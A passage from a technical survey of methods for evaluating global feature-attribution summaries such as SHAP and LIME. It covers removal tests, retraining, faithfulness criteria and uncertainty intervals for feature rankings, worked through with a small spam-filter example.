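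This is a 5% improvement on one dataset. The article also split the days at random, and the 22-day returns of neighbouring days overlap, so the test data were not independent of the training data. *Measuring the Driving Forces of Predictive Performance* (2022), which divides performance measures among the features of credit-scoring models, likewise notes that the features contributing most to performance may differ from those contributing most to individual predictions.

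### Comparing directions of change

Even a perfect model with perfect explanations doesn't reach 100% label agreement on every feature, because the label depends on all the features together and each attribution concerns only one. A word like "meeting" may be real evidence against spam and still occur in a spam email. Or suppose a sample is positive when at least two of three independent, evenly split signals are positive, and the model adds up the three signals. The model makes no errors, but in a quarter of the samples a given signal has the opposite sign from the other two, so its label agreement is 75%.

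The closest published measure, direction alignment, avoids this problem. In *From Model Explanation to Data Misinterpretation*, Wang, Ragodos and colleagues (2024) alter one feature of a sample and compare the change in that feature's attribution with the change in the true outcome. Direction alignment is the share of alterations for which the two changes have the same sign. If the true outcome barely changes, they require the attribution to barely change too. For LIME, they multiply the feature's coefficient by the size of the alteration.

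The measure requires knowing what the true outcome would have been after the alteration, so it works only on simulated data. Wang and colleagues created 81 datasets with 5,000 samples each, trained the best model they could find for each, and averaged the alignment over the five features with the largest explanation values. Alignment was high on average and higher for SHAP than for LIME, but on some datasets LIME's alignment fell to about 0.5, close to what guessing would give.

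They also trained models of different quality on the same data and found that a 0.05 increase in accuracy was associated with a 0.104 increase in SHAP's direction alignment. Comparing signs with the truth therefore partly measures the model here too, even though the comparison isolates one feature at a time. High accuracy didn't guarantee alignment, because equally accurate models can use the features differently, especially when the features are correlated. This matters because about 42.5% of the 181 papers they reviewed, all of which used SHAP or LIME, treated the explanations as evidence about the data and not only about the model.

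When the true outcomes are unknown, people can compare the signs of the attributions with the signs they expect. *From Abstract to Actionable* (2025) explains house prices by comparing pairs of houses. It assumes that more floor area and a better building grade should raise the price and that traffic noise should lower it, then reports how often the attributions have the expected sign. Its pairwise methods produced the expected sign most often for all three features. The test does not show whether an unexpected sign comes from the explanation or from the model. If a model has learned that noisy streets are expensive, a faithful explanation would fail the test.

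Sign consistency is also easily confused with label agreement, but it is calculated without the true labels. *Evaluating the Causal Faithfulness of SHAP as a Candidate Attribution Method* reports it as the share of samples in which a feature's SHAP value has that feature's majority sign, to check how well the signed mean represents individual samples. In the spam table, A agrees perfectly with the true labels but has a sign consistency of only 50%, because it correctly pushes half the emails toward spam and half away from it. The uninformative constant feature has a sign consistency of 100%.

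### Other quantities called trust or agreement

Ribeiro and colleagues simulated users' trust in predictions without using true labels. They randomly marked 25% of the words in product reviews as untrustworthy and counted a prediction as untrustworthy if deleting those words from the review changed it. A simulated user, who saw only the explanation, subtracted the marked words' attributions and distrusted the prediction if this changed the prediction implied by the explanation. The experiment was scored by F1, which combines the share of trusted predictions that were trustworthy with the share of trustworthy predictions that the user trusted.

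LIME scored significantly higher than the three alternatives for every classifier, on both book and DVD reviews. The experiment measures whether an explanation predicts how the model reacts to deletions, which is a form of faithfulness, so a wrong prediction by the model could still count as trustworthy.

Two of the alternatives were at a disadvantage because they gave no sizes for their attributions. For these two, the simulated user distrusted every prediction whose explanation contained a marked word. Ten randomly chosen words have about a 6% chance (0.75^10) of including no marked word, so the user would have distrusted nearly every prediction that came with a random explanation. The user judged Parzen, a gradient-based alternative, by the same rule as LIME, so that comparison is more informative.

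The Trust Index concerns attributes, which are visible properties such as roundness, and not attributions. Gallée, Xiong and colleagues (2026), in *FunnyNodules*, generated artificial images resembling lung nodules, each with six known attributes and a diagnosis that follows from them by a fixed rule. Their models predict both the attributes and the diagnosis. If $P$ is the performance on the diagnosis and $\bar{A}$ the average performance on the attributes, the index is

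$$TI = P - \frac{\bar{A}}{P}$$

The index should ideally be near 0. Gallée and colleagues interpret a positive value as a sign that the model predicts the diagnosis well without having learned the attributes, so its reasoning shouldn't be trusted. A negative value means that the model recognises the attributes but hasn't learned how the diagnosis follows from them. With 500 training images, the DenseNet-121 network had a perfect diagnosis score and an index of 0.083, which implies an attribute performance of 0.917.

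The formula does not quite match this interpretation, because the index is 0 when $\bar{A} = P^2$, not when the two performances are equal. With 100 training images, another network, ResNet-50, scored 0.828 on the diagnosis and −0.225 on the index. These values imply an attribute score of 0.872, which is close to the diagnosis score, although the index suggests a clear imbalance. A model that scores 0.8 on the diagnosis and 0.64 on the attributes would get the ideal index of 0. Gallée and colleagues describe the index as a comparative diagnostic without an absolute threshold. The comparison is safest between models with similar diagnosis scores.

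Three other works use "trust" to describe the quality of the explanation, and none of these uses involves the true label. LEAF's measures are meant to show whether a user can trust an explanation. One of them measures how similar the selected features are when the explainer runs again on the same sample. On a heart disease dataset, this similarity depended little on whether the model had classified the sample correctly. In *Model Agnostic Multilevel Explanations* (2020), an explanation can be trusted if it reproduces the model's behaviour. The textbook *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023) describes SHAP scores as less trustworthy when they come from random sampling with a large variance.

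"Label agreement" also has an established meaning in research that explains a prediction by retrieving the training examples that influenced it most. It is the share of the top $K$ retrieved examples that have the same label as the test example. *On Sample Based Explanation Methods for NLP* (Zhang, Huang and colleagues, 2021) criticises the measure's underlying assumption as over-simplified and proposes comparing the meaning of the texts instead. A retrieved review can have the same label as the test review but be about something else. *Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* (2023) defines "sign agreement", which compares the signs that two explainers give to their top features.

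A last group of measures compares attributions with evidence that people have marked, such as the region of an X-ray that shows a disease. This comes closer to checking the reasons for a prediction than comparing signs with a label does. But such marks are expensive, and sometimes nobody can provide them. For example, Jethani and colleagues mention a network that predicts diabetes from heart recordings, where practitioners don't yet know which part of the signal is informative.

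Artificial images come with exact marks of the regions that define each attribute, such as the spikes on a nodule's edge. Gallée and colleagues compared one model's heatmaps with these regions. The heatmaps followed the nodule's general outline but matched the specific regions poorly, although the model predicted the attributes well when it had enough training data. Either the model uses other parts of the image or the heatmaps don't show what it uses, and this comparison is not enough to determine which.

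In *AttributionLab*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2023) show that a network can reach perfect accuracy without using all the evidence that determines the label. They trained a network on images in which objects at the centre and edge determined the label, and it reached 100% accuracy using only the objects at the edge. An explanation that ignored the centre would have failed a comparison with the intended evidence, even though it described the network correctly.

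They therefore set a network's weights by hand, so that they knew which pixels it used and in which direction. The network finds the most common colour in an image, and pixels of a competing colour count against the answer. If $g_k$ is 1 for the pixels that the network uses and 0 for the others, and $a_k$ is the attribution of pixel $k$, their precision is

$$\frac{\sum_k |a_k g_k|}{\sum_k |a_k|}$$

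Like the magnitude-weighted label agreement, this score divides the correctly placed attribution by the total, but correctness is defined by the network itself. Positive attributions were also compared with the pixels that count for the answer, and negative attributions with those that count against it. DeepSHAP, a version of SHAP for neural networks, found the right pixels but gave opposite signs to some neighbouring pixels of nearly the same colour. An explainer can therefore identify which features a model uses and still get their signs wrong, and any score based on signs will then count the explainer's mistakes against the model.

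## Testing a global summary against the model, and why no standard test exists

True labels cannot show whether an explanation is faithful, so researchers usually test explanations by changing the input and running the model again. In the removal test, they delete features in order of claimed importance and measure how far the output falls. The output should fall quickly if the top-ranked features affect it most.

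### Removing features in order

Samek and colleagues designed a removal test for local explanations, in which each document has its own ranking of words. Van der Linden and colleagues adapted it to global summaries by applying one ranking to every document. Their version has four steps:

1. Use the global summary to rank every word in the vocabulary.
2. In each document, delete whichever of its words ranks highest, and run the model on what is left.
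3. Delete the next highest, and continue until $K$ words are gone.
4. After each deletion, record how far the probability of the predicted class has fallen.

The score averages these falls over deletions and documents. Its name is AOPC, for "area over the perturbation curve":

$$\text{AOPC}_{\text{global}} = \frac{1}{K+1}\cdot\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\sum_{k=0}^{K}\Bigl[f\bigl(x_i^{(0)}\bigr) - f\bigl(x_i^{(k)}\bigr)\Bigr]$$

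Here $x_i^{(k)}$ is document $i$ after $k$ deletions, and $f$ gives the probability of the predicted class. The term for $k = 0$ is always 0. The researchers plot the score against $K$ and compare it with the score for deleting words at random. A good ranking gives a high curve that is steepest at the start. The test doesn't require true labels. It checks only the order of the features, so two summaries with the same ranking get the same result even if their importance values differ.

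For the spam filter, we can replace the probability with the size of the output in the direction of the original prediction. Email 2, with an output of −0.3 and a prediction of "legitimate", starts at 0.3. Once an email has no features left, its value stays at 0.

| Order of removal | $K=1$ | $K=2$ | $K=3$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| C, B, A (mean absolute attribution, LIME's score) | 0.17 | 0.34 | 0.44 |
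| B, C, A (average over non-zero attributions) | 0.41 | 0.51 | 0.56 |
| Random (average over all orders) | 0.15 | 0.31 | 0.41 |

The order by mean absolute attribution is barely better than a random one. The first two rows differ only because of email 5, the only email that contains B. In the other five emails, both orders delete C and then A. In email 5, C pushes against the prediction, so deleting it first makes the filter more confident, which counts as a negative fall.

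The test therefore compares features only within the documents where they occur together, so rarity doesn't count against a feature. Another removal test would delete one feature from the whole mailbox and add up the absolute changes in the output. For this filter, the totals are $n$ times the mean absolute attributions, so that test would put C first. Deleting words document by document favors summaries that measure a word's effect where it occurs, whereas dataset-wide deletion favors those that also count how often the word occurs.

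### The 2019 experiment

Van der Linden and colleagues ran their test on two text classifiers. The first was an LSTM, a network that processes text one word at a time. It classified sentences as positive or negative, using 1,000 sentences each from IMDB, Amazon and Yelp, with an accuracy of 0.85. The second was a convolutional network, which detects patterns in short runs of words. It classified posts from the 20 Newsgroups collection, about 20,000 posts on 20 subjects, with an accuracy of about 0.75.

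They computed LIME explanations for a separate test set and combined them with three formulas (LIME's own score, the average over occurrences and the homogeneity-weighted score). They deleted up to 20 words per sentence and up to 50 per post, and averaged the random baseline over five runs.

On both tasks, the curve for LIME's score was only slightly above the random one and started just as steeply, so the first words removed affected the predictions no more than random words did. This makes sense if common words such as "the" top the ranking, because the test then deletes them first from nearly every document. The other two formulas gave higher curves that started much more steeply. Averaging over occurrences did slightly better on the sentences, and homogeneity weighting did better by a wider margin on the newsgroup posts.

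The paper reports these results only as curves, without giving the size of the differences. It tests only one explainer and one network per task, and both networks are tiny by current standards. The result may not carry over to other kinds of explanation. In the later experiment with anchors, LIME's square-root score did about as well as homogeneity weighting in a removal test.

Van der Linden and colleagues suggest that different formulas performed best on the two tasks because the tasks had different numbers of classes. With two classes, evidence against one is evidence for the other, so each explanation covers both. With 20 classes, an explanation covers only the predicted class, so averaging over occurrences penalises words that matter for a single class. This may be right, but the tasks also differed in network, document length and amount of data, so the experiment cannot isolate the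 effect of the number of classes.

They also plotted the top ten words per class for eight of the newsgroups. The top words by LIME's score included common words and punctuation alongside more distinctive words, while those by homogeneity weighting clearly belonged to particular subjects. This difference is evidence of plausibility more than faithfulness. The classifier that Ribeiro and colleagues trained on newsgroup posts relied on header words such as "Posting" and "Host", so a faithful summary of such a model should list words that look irrelevant.

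### What deletion does to the input

Removing a document's most informative words may leave a text unlike anything in the training data, and the model may respond to it erratically. *The Blame Problem in Evaluating Local Explanations, and How to Tackle it* argues that a removal test therefore cannot show whether the explanation or the model is at fault. In its example, a network labels a photograph as an indigo bunting, and LIME gives high importance to the bird's body. When the body is deleted, the network still recognises a bird. The test treats this as an error in LIME's explanation, but the paper attributes it to the network's unreliable predictions on images with parts removed.

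A simpler possibility is that the network can also recognise the bird from what remains. Such redundancy can mislead a removal test even when the model behaves sensibly. Suppose a filter's spam score is 0.8 if an email contains "free" or "winner" or both, plus 0.1 if it contains "today". In an email with all three words, deleting "free" changes nothing, because "winner" is still there, and deleting "today" lowers the score by 0.1. Which ranking does better therefore depends on how many words the tester deletes. After one deletion, a ranking that starts with "today" scores higher than one that starts with "free". After three deletions, the order "free", "winner", "today" has an AOPC of 0.425, against 0.275 for "today", "free", "winner".

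The tester also has to choose a replacement for each deleted feature, such as a blank or the feature's average value. *The Blame Problem* cites evidence that this choice can severely affect which explainer comes out best. It adds that nobody has established how large a fall is large enough, and that falls vary enormously between models and datasets. Van der Linden and colleagues partly dealt with this by comparing each ranking with random removal on the same model, which gives the scores a reference point.

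A related problem is that many explainers make the same kind of alterations as the tests. *Evaluating Model Explanations without Ground Truth* (Rawal, Fu and colleagues, 2025) considers tests that measure how well the attributions predict the model's output on altered copies of a sample. For each way of altering the sample, some set of attributions has the lowest error, so an explainer that computes this set is guaranteed the best score. With squared error and Gaussian noise, that explainer is a version of LIME, and its attributions approach the model's gradient as the noise shrinks. If the alterations replace features with their average values, with suitable weights, the explainer is SHAP.

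Whoever chooses the alterations therefore also determines which method scores better. That is fine if they want to know how the model responds to those particular alterations, but the result is not independent evidence that SHAP is better than LIME.

Rawal and colleagues also show that a test's result can depend on the size of the alteration. Their model predicts class 1 whenever the first of two features is positive, and ignores the second. They test explanations of its prediction at the point (2, 2) by adding noise to the feature that each explanation ranks first. With little noise, the point stays on the same side of the boundary whichever feature is altered, so the output does not change and the test cannot distinguish the right explanation from the wrong one. More noise can separate them, but many of the altered points lie far from any real data.

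### Retraining, and data with known answers

A tester can avoid running a model on unfamiliar inputs by deleting a feature from the whole dataset and training a new model without it. The feature's importance should then match the loss of accuracy. *The Blame Problem* notes that this works better for global summaries than for local explanations. In a global summary, the important features are the same for every sample, so the tester can remove a whole column, and the comparison resembles a controlled experiment. In local explanations, they may differ between samples, and blanking different parts of each sample can create new patterns in the data.

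The objection is that the new model may not represent the old one. Suppose we train the most accurate possible filter on the six spam emails. With all three features, it gets all six right, because A alone determines the label. Retrained without B or without C, it still gets all six right, but without A it gets only four. Retraining therefore ranks A first and gives B and C no importance. This ranking helps us decide which features to drop, but it doesn't describe the existing filter, whose outputs depend most on C.

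Another approach is to generate artificial data from a known rule, train a model on them, and check whether the explanations recover the rule. In one such dataset with ten features, features 2 to 5 determine the label when the first feature is drawn from a bell curve centred at 3, and features 6 to 9 determine it when the first feature is drawn from one centred at −3. The test assumes that the model has learned this rule. *The Blame Problem* shows a case where this assumption fails. The generating rule ignored a feature in one cluster of the data, but the trained network's nearest decision boundary used that feature to separate the cluster from its neighbours. The test would have penalised a faithful explanation for crediting that feature.

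Testers can avoid this assumption by taking the right answer from the model itself, if the model is simple enough. For logistic regression, the log-odds are a sum of terms $w_j x_{ij}$, so each term is a natural reference for one attribution. But people want explanations for more complex models, and an explainer that works on logistic regression may fail on a large neural network.

Some benchmarks use the bare weights $w_j$ as the right answer for every sample. Rawal, Delaney and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating the Ability of Explanations to Disambiguate Models in a Rashomon Set*, object that this favors a single "global" explanation over explanations suited to each sample. This is not a problem for a global summary, which should give a single answer, but their other objection still applies. If the test compares only ranks and signs, a model with weights of 0.99 and 0.01 has the same right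 answer as one with weights of 0.99 and 0.98, although the first model nearly ignores its second feature. The weights also leave out how much each feature varies, which mean absolute attribution includes.

Even when the exact answer is known, the tester must choose how to measure closeness to it. The exact mean absolute attributions of A, B and C are 0.2, 0.4 and 0.5. Suppose one explainer gives 0.02, 0.04 and 0.05, and another gives 0.2, 0.5 and 0.4. The first has a perfect rank correlation with the exact values, while the second scores 0.5. But the second is much closer in Euclidean distance (0.14 against 0.60).

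### Testing without deletion or a known answer

Rawal and colleagues propose AXE, which tests whether the features that an explanation ranks highest are enough to predict the model's output on real data. It uses no altered inputs or reference explanation. For each sample, AXE takes the $n$ features with the largest absolute attributions and finds the $k$ samples most similar on those features alone. It then predicts the model's output for the sample from the model's outputs for these neighbours. The score is the share of correct predictions. Repeating this for every $n$ and taking the area under the resulting curve makes the score depend on the whole ranking.

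In the example with the point (2, 2), the neighbours on the first feature all belong to class 1, so an explanation that ranks this feature first scores close to 1. The neighbours on the second feature are split between the classes, so an explanation that ranks it first scores about 0.5.

The main experiment concerns fairwashing, which means making a discriminatory model look fair. The researchers used a published attack that builds models whose decisions depend only on a protected attribute, such as sex or race, but LIME or SHAP ranks a harmless feature as most important. The attack works because the models behave differently on the artificial inputs that these explainers generate. AXE scored the true explanation above the false ones in all ten combinations of dataset and attack. A test that alters the top-ranked feature did so in seven, and a test that alters the unimportant features did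 so in three.

This is good evidence that tests based on altered inputs are vulnerable to an attack on altered inputs, but weaker evidence that AXE works in general, because the setting suits it unusually well. A single feature almost completely determined each model's decisions, so it was bound to predict them. The true explanations scored at least 0.955 and the false ones at most 0.765.

Ordinary models are harder to test against, because a feature can predict a model's output without the model using it. If two words always appear together and a filter uses only one of them, AXE gives an explanation that names the wrong word the same score as one that names the right word. Conditional SHAP has the same weakness, because both methods use only combinations of features found in the data, and those cannot show which of the two words the filter uses. Finding out requires an unnatural input that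 contains one word without the other.

Rawal and colleagues designed AXE for local explanations, but we can adapt it to a global summary by using the same top features for every sample. In the spam table, we predict the filter's output for each email by majority vote among the emails with the same value of the top feature, including the email itself. With C as the top feature, the vote predicts five of the six outputs correctly. With A or B, it predicts four, no better than predicting spam every time. The adapted AXE therefore favors the order C, B, A, while $\text{AOPC}_{\text{global}}$ favors B, C, A. Both tests use the same filter and emails, and the disagreement doesn't come from an error in either test.

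### Changing features inside a language model

Testers can also change something inside the model instead of its input. *Evaluating the Causal Faithfulness of SHAP as a Candidate Attribution Method* does this with GPT-2 Small, a language model with 124 million parameters. The features in this test are directions in the model's internal activity that a separate network, a sparse autoencoder, has learned. Most of them are inactive in any given sentence.

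The researchers trained a small classifier, called a probe, to tell from these features whether a movie review was positive, and used SHAP to explain the probe. They then switched features off or turned them up in the language model and measured the change in its preference for "wonderful" over "awful" as the next word. If the attributions are faithful, a feature with a large attribution should cause a large change, and the sign of the attribution should match the direction of the change. The researchers call these two properties importance and direction, and measure each with a rank correlation.

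The researchers computed a global score by averaging each feature's signed SHAP values over 2,000 sentences, then compared it with the effects of turning up each of 116 features. The correlation for importance was 0.26 with a linear probe and 0.28 with a small neural network as the probe. For direction, the correlations were −0.05 and −0.16, and neither is clearly different from 0. The linear probe's raw weights, which need no extra computation, did better on direction (0.41) and worse on importance (0.10).

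Even the results for importance are fragile. When the researchers repeated the analysis on ten random draws of 20 features, none of the correlations remained significant after correction for the number of tests.

They also compared the global average with the SHAP values of individual sentences by switching features off in 100 sentences. The candidates for each sentence were its own top 20 features and the global top 20. Each table cell gives the figure for the linear probe first, then the neural probe.

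| Average correlation with the measured effects | SHAP values of the sentence | Global average |
|---|---|---|
| Importance, all candidates | 0.41, 0.35 | −0.27, −0.22 |
| Importance, active features only | 0.20, 0.08 | 0.29, 0.37 |
| Direction, all candidates | 0.14, 0.10 | −0.16, −0.24 |
| Direction, active features only | 0.14, 0.09 | −0.31, −0.44 |

A sentence's own SHAP values have an easy advantage in importance over the global average, because the features with the highest global averages are inactive in most sentences and switching off an inactive feature changes nothing. Among active features that advantage disappears, and with the neural probe the global average does significantly better. The researchers conclude that the information lost in averaging is about direction in individual examples. However, the sentence-level values are themselves only weakly correlated with direction,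 and most of the gap comes from the global average's negative correlations.

Part of this result may come from using the signed mean. A linear model's signed means are all 0 when the baseline is the average of the same samples. Here the baseline was the average of 100 other random sentences from the same dataset, so a feature's global score for the linear probe differs from 0 only by chance, and its sign is largely random. The score's magnitude still tends to be larger for features that vary more. This would explain why the average keeps some information about importance but loses direction. The argument does not apply directly to the neural probe, where the global average also did badly on direction. The study did not test mean absolute attribution, which has no sign.

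Here too, a bad score could have more than one cause. SHAP explained the probe, but the researchers deliberately measured effects on the language model's output. If the probe uses the features differently from the language model, SHAP can score badly even when it is perfectly faithful to the probe.

To check that their method could detect a real effect, the researchers edited sentences themselves so they would know the cause of any change. When they added a clause such as "it was" followed by a sentiment word, SHAP distinguished the features whose activity had changed from randomly chosen ones with a score of 0.79, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. When they deleted a sentence's only sentiment word, the score was 0.52, although the model's output moved in the expected direction in 77% of cases. They suggest that a deletion spreads small changes over many features. If so, removing features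 one at a time could show no effect from any of them, even though they matter together.

SHAP and two gradient-based methods agreed with one another much more closely than with the measured effects. Correlations between their rankings for the neural probe ranged from 0.42 to 0.80. Agreement between explainers is therefore poor evidence that any of them is faithful.

### How many tests there are

Dembinsky, Lucieri and colleagues (2025), in *Unifying VXAI*, reviewed methods for evaluating explanations without human subjects. They found 362 relevant publications and sorted their metrics into 41 groups. They also list 30 earlier reviews and conclude that the field still has no standardised protocol and no consensus on suitable metrics. Rawal and colleagues cite a survey of about 300 papers that introduced new explanation methods, in which one in three relied entirely on anecdotal evidence and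 one in seven included a user study.

Some of the 41 groups measure different properties. Dembinsky and colleagues sort them by seven desirable properties, including fidelity to the model, brevity, stability and low computational demand. A metric for brevity and one for fidelity can rank two explanations differently without contradicting each other.

Few of these metrics seem to have been designed for global summaries. The review's totals cover all types of explanation and do not show how many apply to global summaries. But all nine metrics that Rawal and colleagues compare, including their own, score explanations of single predictions. So do the eight criteria that Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (2026) analyse in detail in *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness*. One of the eight is the local removal test that van der Linden and colleagues adapted.

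### Disagreement about measurement and about purpose

Shanklin and colleagues ask why criteria that are all presented as measures of faithfulness disagree. They show that each of the eight criteria combines three choices: which inputs to compare with the original, which change in the output counts in the explanation's favor, and how to combine the results into one number. Five of the criteria are below.

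| Criterion | Compares the input with | Counts in favor | Combines by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comprehensiveness | the input without the selected features | a fall in the output | one comparison |
| Sufficiency | the selected features alone | an output that stays high | one comparison |
| AOPC | inputs without the top 1, 2, 3, … features | a fall in the output | mean |
| Infidelity | randomly altered inputs | attributions that predict the change | mean squared error |
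| Faithfulness correlation | inputs with random sets of features replaced | larger changes where the attributions sum to more | correlation |

They call two criteria non-equivalent if the criteria rank two explanations in opposite orders in at least one case, and they prove that comprehensiveness, sufficiency and infidelity are all non-equivalent. The filter that checks for "free" or "winner" gives a simple example. Suppose one explanation of the email with all three words names only "free" and another names only "today". Removing "free" leaves the score unchanged, while removing "today" lowers it by 0.1, so "today" does better on comprehensiveness. Keeping only "free" gives a score of 0.8, close to the original 0.9, while keeping only "today" gives 0.1, so "free" does better on sufficiency.

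More careful measurement wouldn't settle this, because both calculations are exact. The two criteria test different claims: that the prediction depends on the named word, and that the named word is enough to support it. A list of attributions doesn't show which claim is meant. Shanklin and colleagues argue that most of the disagreement they analyse is of this kind. Everyone agrees that a faithful explanation is true of some aspect of the model's behaviour, but they differ on which aspect.

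Disagreement about measurement is easier to resolve. Two testers may agree to delete a feature by replacing it with typical values, yet get different results because one used 10 replacements and the other 1,000. Using more samples would bring their results into agreement. Some choices could cause either kind of disagreement. Shanklin and colleagues mention the reference value for a removed feature, which can be a technical detail in one setting and part of the claim in another.

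The case study is the notice that US lenders must send when they refuse credit, stating the principal reasons. Researchers at the bank Wells Fargo proposed choosing the reasons with a version of Shapley values that compares the applicant with an approved reference profile. The notice would name the factors with the largest contributions. The official interpretation of the rules gives two example methods for choosing reasons. One compares the applicant with people at or slightly above the passing score, and the other with everyone who applied. An applicant whose income is average among all applicants but low among those who barely passed could get different reasons from the two methods, and both sets of reasons would describe the model correctly.

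The law narrows the choice, because the reasons must be factors that the lender actually scored, and no principal reason may be left out. The purpose of the notices also matters, which is to discourage discrimination and help people improve their applications. Shanklin and colleagues find that these considerations justify some of the choices in the bank's procedure and leave others open.

A global summary adds further choices to those in their analysis, such as which inputs to include and whether a frequent feature should count for more. The right choices depend on the summary's purpose, so setting a standard test would mean picking one purpose for everyone. In the spam filter example, an engineer who wants to know which feature moves the most total score across the mailbox should delete each feature everywhere, which puts C first. If the engineer wants to know which features have the strongest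 effect in the emails that contain them, deleting within each email is more suitable and puts B first. For someone about to train a new filter, retraining is the relevant test, and it puts A first.

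## How far a global summary depends on the sample, the method and the model

Even if everyone agrees on the purpose of a global summary, its ranking may change when the engineer explains a different set of emails, uses another explainer or trains another equally accurate filter. A check for one of these sources of variation can miss the other two.

### Explaining different samples

Mean absolute attribution is an average over samples, so it has the usual standard error:

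$$\text{SE}(\Phi_j) = \frac{s_j}{\sqrt{n}}$$

Here $s_j$ is the standard deviation of the absolute attributions in column $j$. For B, these are 2.4 once and 0 five times, so $s_j = 0.98$ and the standard error is 0.4, as large as the score. For A and C the standard error is 0, because their absolute attributions don't vary.

The textbook 95% interval for B, 0.4 ± 1.96 × 0.4, runs from −0.38 to 1.18, although the score can't be negative. The bootstrap avoids this problem. It draws six emails from the table with replacement, so some can appear more than once and others not at all, recomputes the scores, and repeats this thousands of times. Here we can work out the result exactly, because B's score is 0.4 times the number of copies of email 5.

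| Copies of email 5 | Probability | B's score | Order |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 33% | 0 | C, A, B |
| 1 | 40% | 0.4 | C, B, A |
| 2 or more | 26% | 0.8 or more | B, C, A |

The percentile interval covers the middle 95% of the redrawn scores, which is 0 to 1.2 for B. The same interval for ranks is first to third for B, first to second for C, and second to third for A.

The bootstrap can only reuse emails already in the sample. If the sample lacked email 5, B would score 0 in every draw and its interval would have no width. But a feature that occurs in 39% of all emails has a 5% chance of being absent from a sample of six.

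Rare features need much larger samples. If a feature occurs in a share $r$ of emails and always has the same effect, its standard error divided by its score is about $\sqrt{(1-r)/(rn)}$, where $n$ is the number of emails sampled. Reducing this ratio to 10% takes 500 emails if the feature occurs in one email in six, and 9,900 if it occurs in one in a hundred.

Ranks can also be unstable in ordinary models. Neuhof and Benjamini (2023), in *Confident Feature Ranking*, explained a model of bicycle rentals using samples of 50 observations. Month and working day swapped places depending on the sample. One ranking appeared in 69.4% of 1,000 samples and the other in 29.1%.

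They also found that simple bootstrap intervals for ranks fail to cover the true ranks, which are the ranks an infinite sample would give for the same model and method. One likely reason is that every redraw comes from the same sample, so a feature that ranks first partly by chance tends to keep that advantage. They instead run a paired t-test on every pair of features and adjust for the number of tests. If $w$ of the $d$ features score significantly higher than feature $j$ and $l$ score significantly lower, the interval for its rank runs from $w+1$ to $d-l$. If the tests are valid, the 95% intervals contain all the true ranks simultaneously with at least 95% probability.

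In the spam table, C exceeds A by 0.3 in every email. But C exceeds B by only 0.1 on average, and B exceeds A by 0.2, each with a standard error of 0.4. The only safe conclusion is that C ranks above A, which gives the same rank intervals as the bootstrap did. (Six emails with one extreme value are really too few for a t-test.)

All these intervals describe one fixed model, so they leave out the uncertainty of the trained model itself, as *How important are the genes to explain the outcome* (2026) points out. That is fine for an engineer who wants to know what this filter relies on, but not for a scientist who uses a model to learn which genes affect a disease.

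Whitehouse, Sawarni and Syrgkanis (2026) show in *Statistical Inference and Learning for Shapley Additive Explanations (SHAP)* that, for the scientist's question, averaging a fitted model's SHAP values gives biased estimates. The bias invalidates the usual confidence intervals unless the model's error shrinks faster than $1/\sqrt{n}$, which they call unattainable. Their method estimates the bias and corrects for it. For mean absolute attribution, they also replace the absolute value, which has a kink at 0, with a smooth curve tuned to be close enough for valid inference.

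A simulation in *Inferring feature importance with uncertainties in high-dimensional data* (2021) shows how a model's errors carry over into estimates of feature importance. Two interacting features affected the outcome, but the fitted model greatly underestimated their effect for some inputs, and the bootstrap intervals for their importance both included 0. The model's SHAP values also showed a trend for a feature that had no effect. Resampling the explained rows can't reveal what the model failed to learn, and bias-corrected bootstrap intervals were almost the same as the simple ones.

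### The φ-table: direction, fidelity and stability

A precise importance score still doesn't show which way a feature pushes the output. Kim, Choi and colleagues (2025), in *φ-Table*, add this and several other columns to a SHAP ranking for models that predict a number:

1. Rank the features by mean absolute SHAP value and keep the top $k$.
2. Rescale these features and the model's outputs to have mean 0 and standard deviation 1, then fit a linear regression that predicts the outputs from the features. The sign of a coefficient gives the feature's direction.
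3. Report each coefficient with a standard error, a 95% interval and a p-value. If the interval includes 0, the direction is ambiguous.
4. Report the fidelity, which is the share of the variance in the model's outputs that the regression reproduces.
5. Resample the explained rows, refit the regression, and measure how much the coefficients change.

If $\hat\beta$ is the original list of coefficients and $\hat\beta^{(b)}$ the list from resample $b$, the relative change is

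$$D^{(b)} = \frac{\lVert \hat\beta^{(b)} - \hat\beta \rVert}{\lVert \hat\beta \rVert}$$

apart from a tiny constant that prevents division by zero. The stability score is the average of $1/(1+D^{(b)})$, so 1 means that the coefficients never change.

With A and C coded as ±1 and B as 1 or 0, a regression on the spam filter's outputs gives coefficients of 0.23 for A, 1.01 for B and 0.56 for C. The fit is perfect, so the fidelity is 1, but fidelity doesn't measure how much a coefficient depends on any one email. Only one email in the sample contains B. A third of the resamples leave it out, and B's coefficient can't be estimated from those.

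The paper's example with Californian house prices shows what the extra columns add:

| Feature | Mean absolute SHAP value | Coefficient | 95% interval | Stability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Median income | 0.534 | 0.780 | 0.761 to 0.799 | 0.990 |
| Average occupancy | 0.194 | −0.028 | −0.122 to 0.066 | 0.149 |
| Latitude | 0.141 | −0.609 | −0.640 to −0.578 | 0.980 |

Average occupancy ranks second, but the regression shows no clear direction for it. This can happen when a feature's effect is U-shaped or depends on other features. For example, if a model's output contains $x^2$ and $x$ is distributed symmetrically around 0, $x$ can have a large mean absolute attribution and a coefficient of exactly 0.

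Kim and colleagues first tested the table on simulated data that included symmetric effects, interactions and near-copies of other features. The two features with simple linear effects always got the right sign, while 56% of the top-ranked features had no clear direction. In just 7% of cases, the regression gave a strong direction to features that had none.

They then applied it to random forests trained on seven real datasets. On bicycle rentals, 36% of the selected features were ambiguous and the fidelity was only 0.40, yet the stability was 0.89. On California housing, the fidelity was higher (0.78) but the stability was lower (0.64). Fidelity and stability can differ because the coefficients of nearly identical features can shift from one to the other without affecting the fit. If a model's output is the sum of two features with a correlation of 0.99, the regression reproduces it perfectly,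 but a small disturbance that favors one feature over the other changes the coefficients by 100 times its own size.

The confidence intervals were less dependable. When the researchers generated the outcomes from a known function, the intervals contained the reference coefficients at least 97% of the time on six of the datasets, but only 75% of the time on California housing. The researchers also acknowledge that the intervals do not account for the use of the same data to select the features in the table.

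The importance scores and their ranks have no uncertainty intervals, which is a larger omission. Most of the uncertainty for the spam filter is in these scores and ranks, so bootstrapping the first column would be useful.

### Running LIME again

LIME fits its linear model to randomly altered copies of the input, so two runs on the same prediction can select different features. In *Why Should You Trust My Explanation?* (2019), Zhang, Song and colleagues ran LIME 100 times on each of several inputs and counted how often each feature was among the top three.

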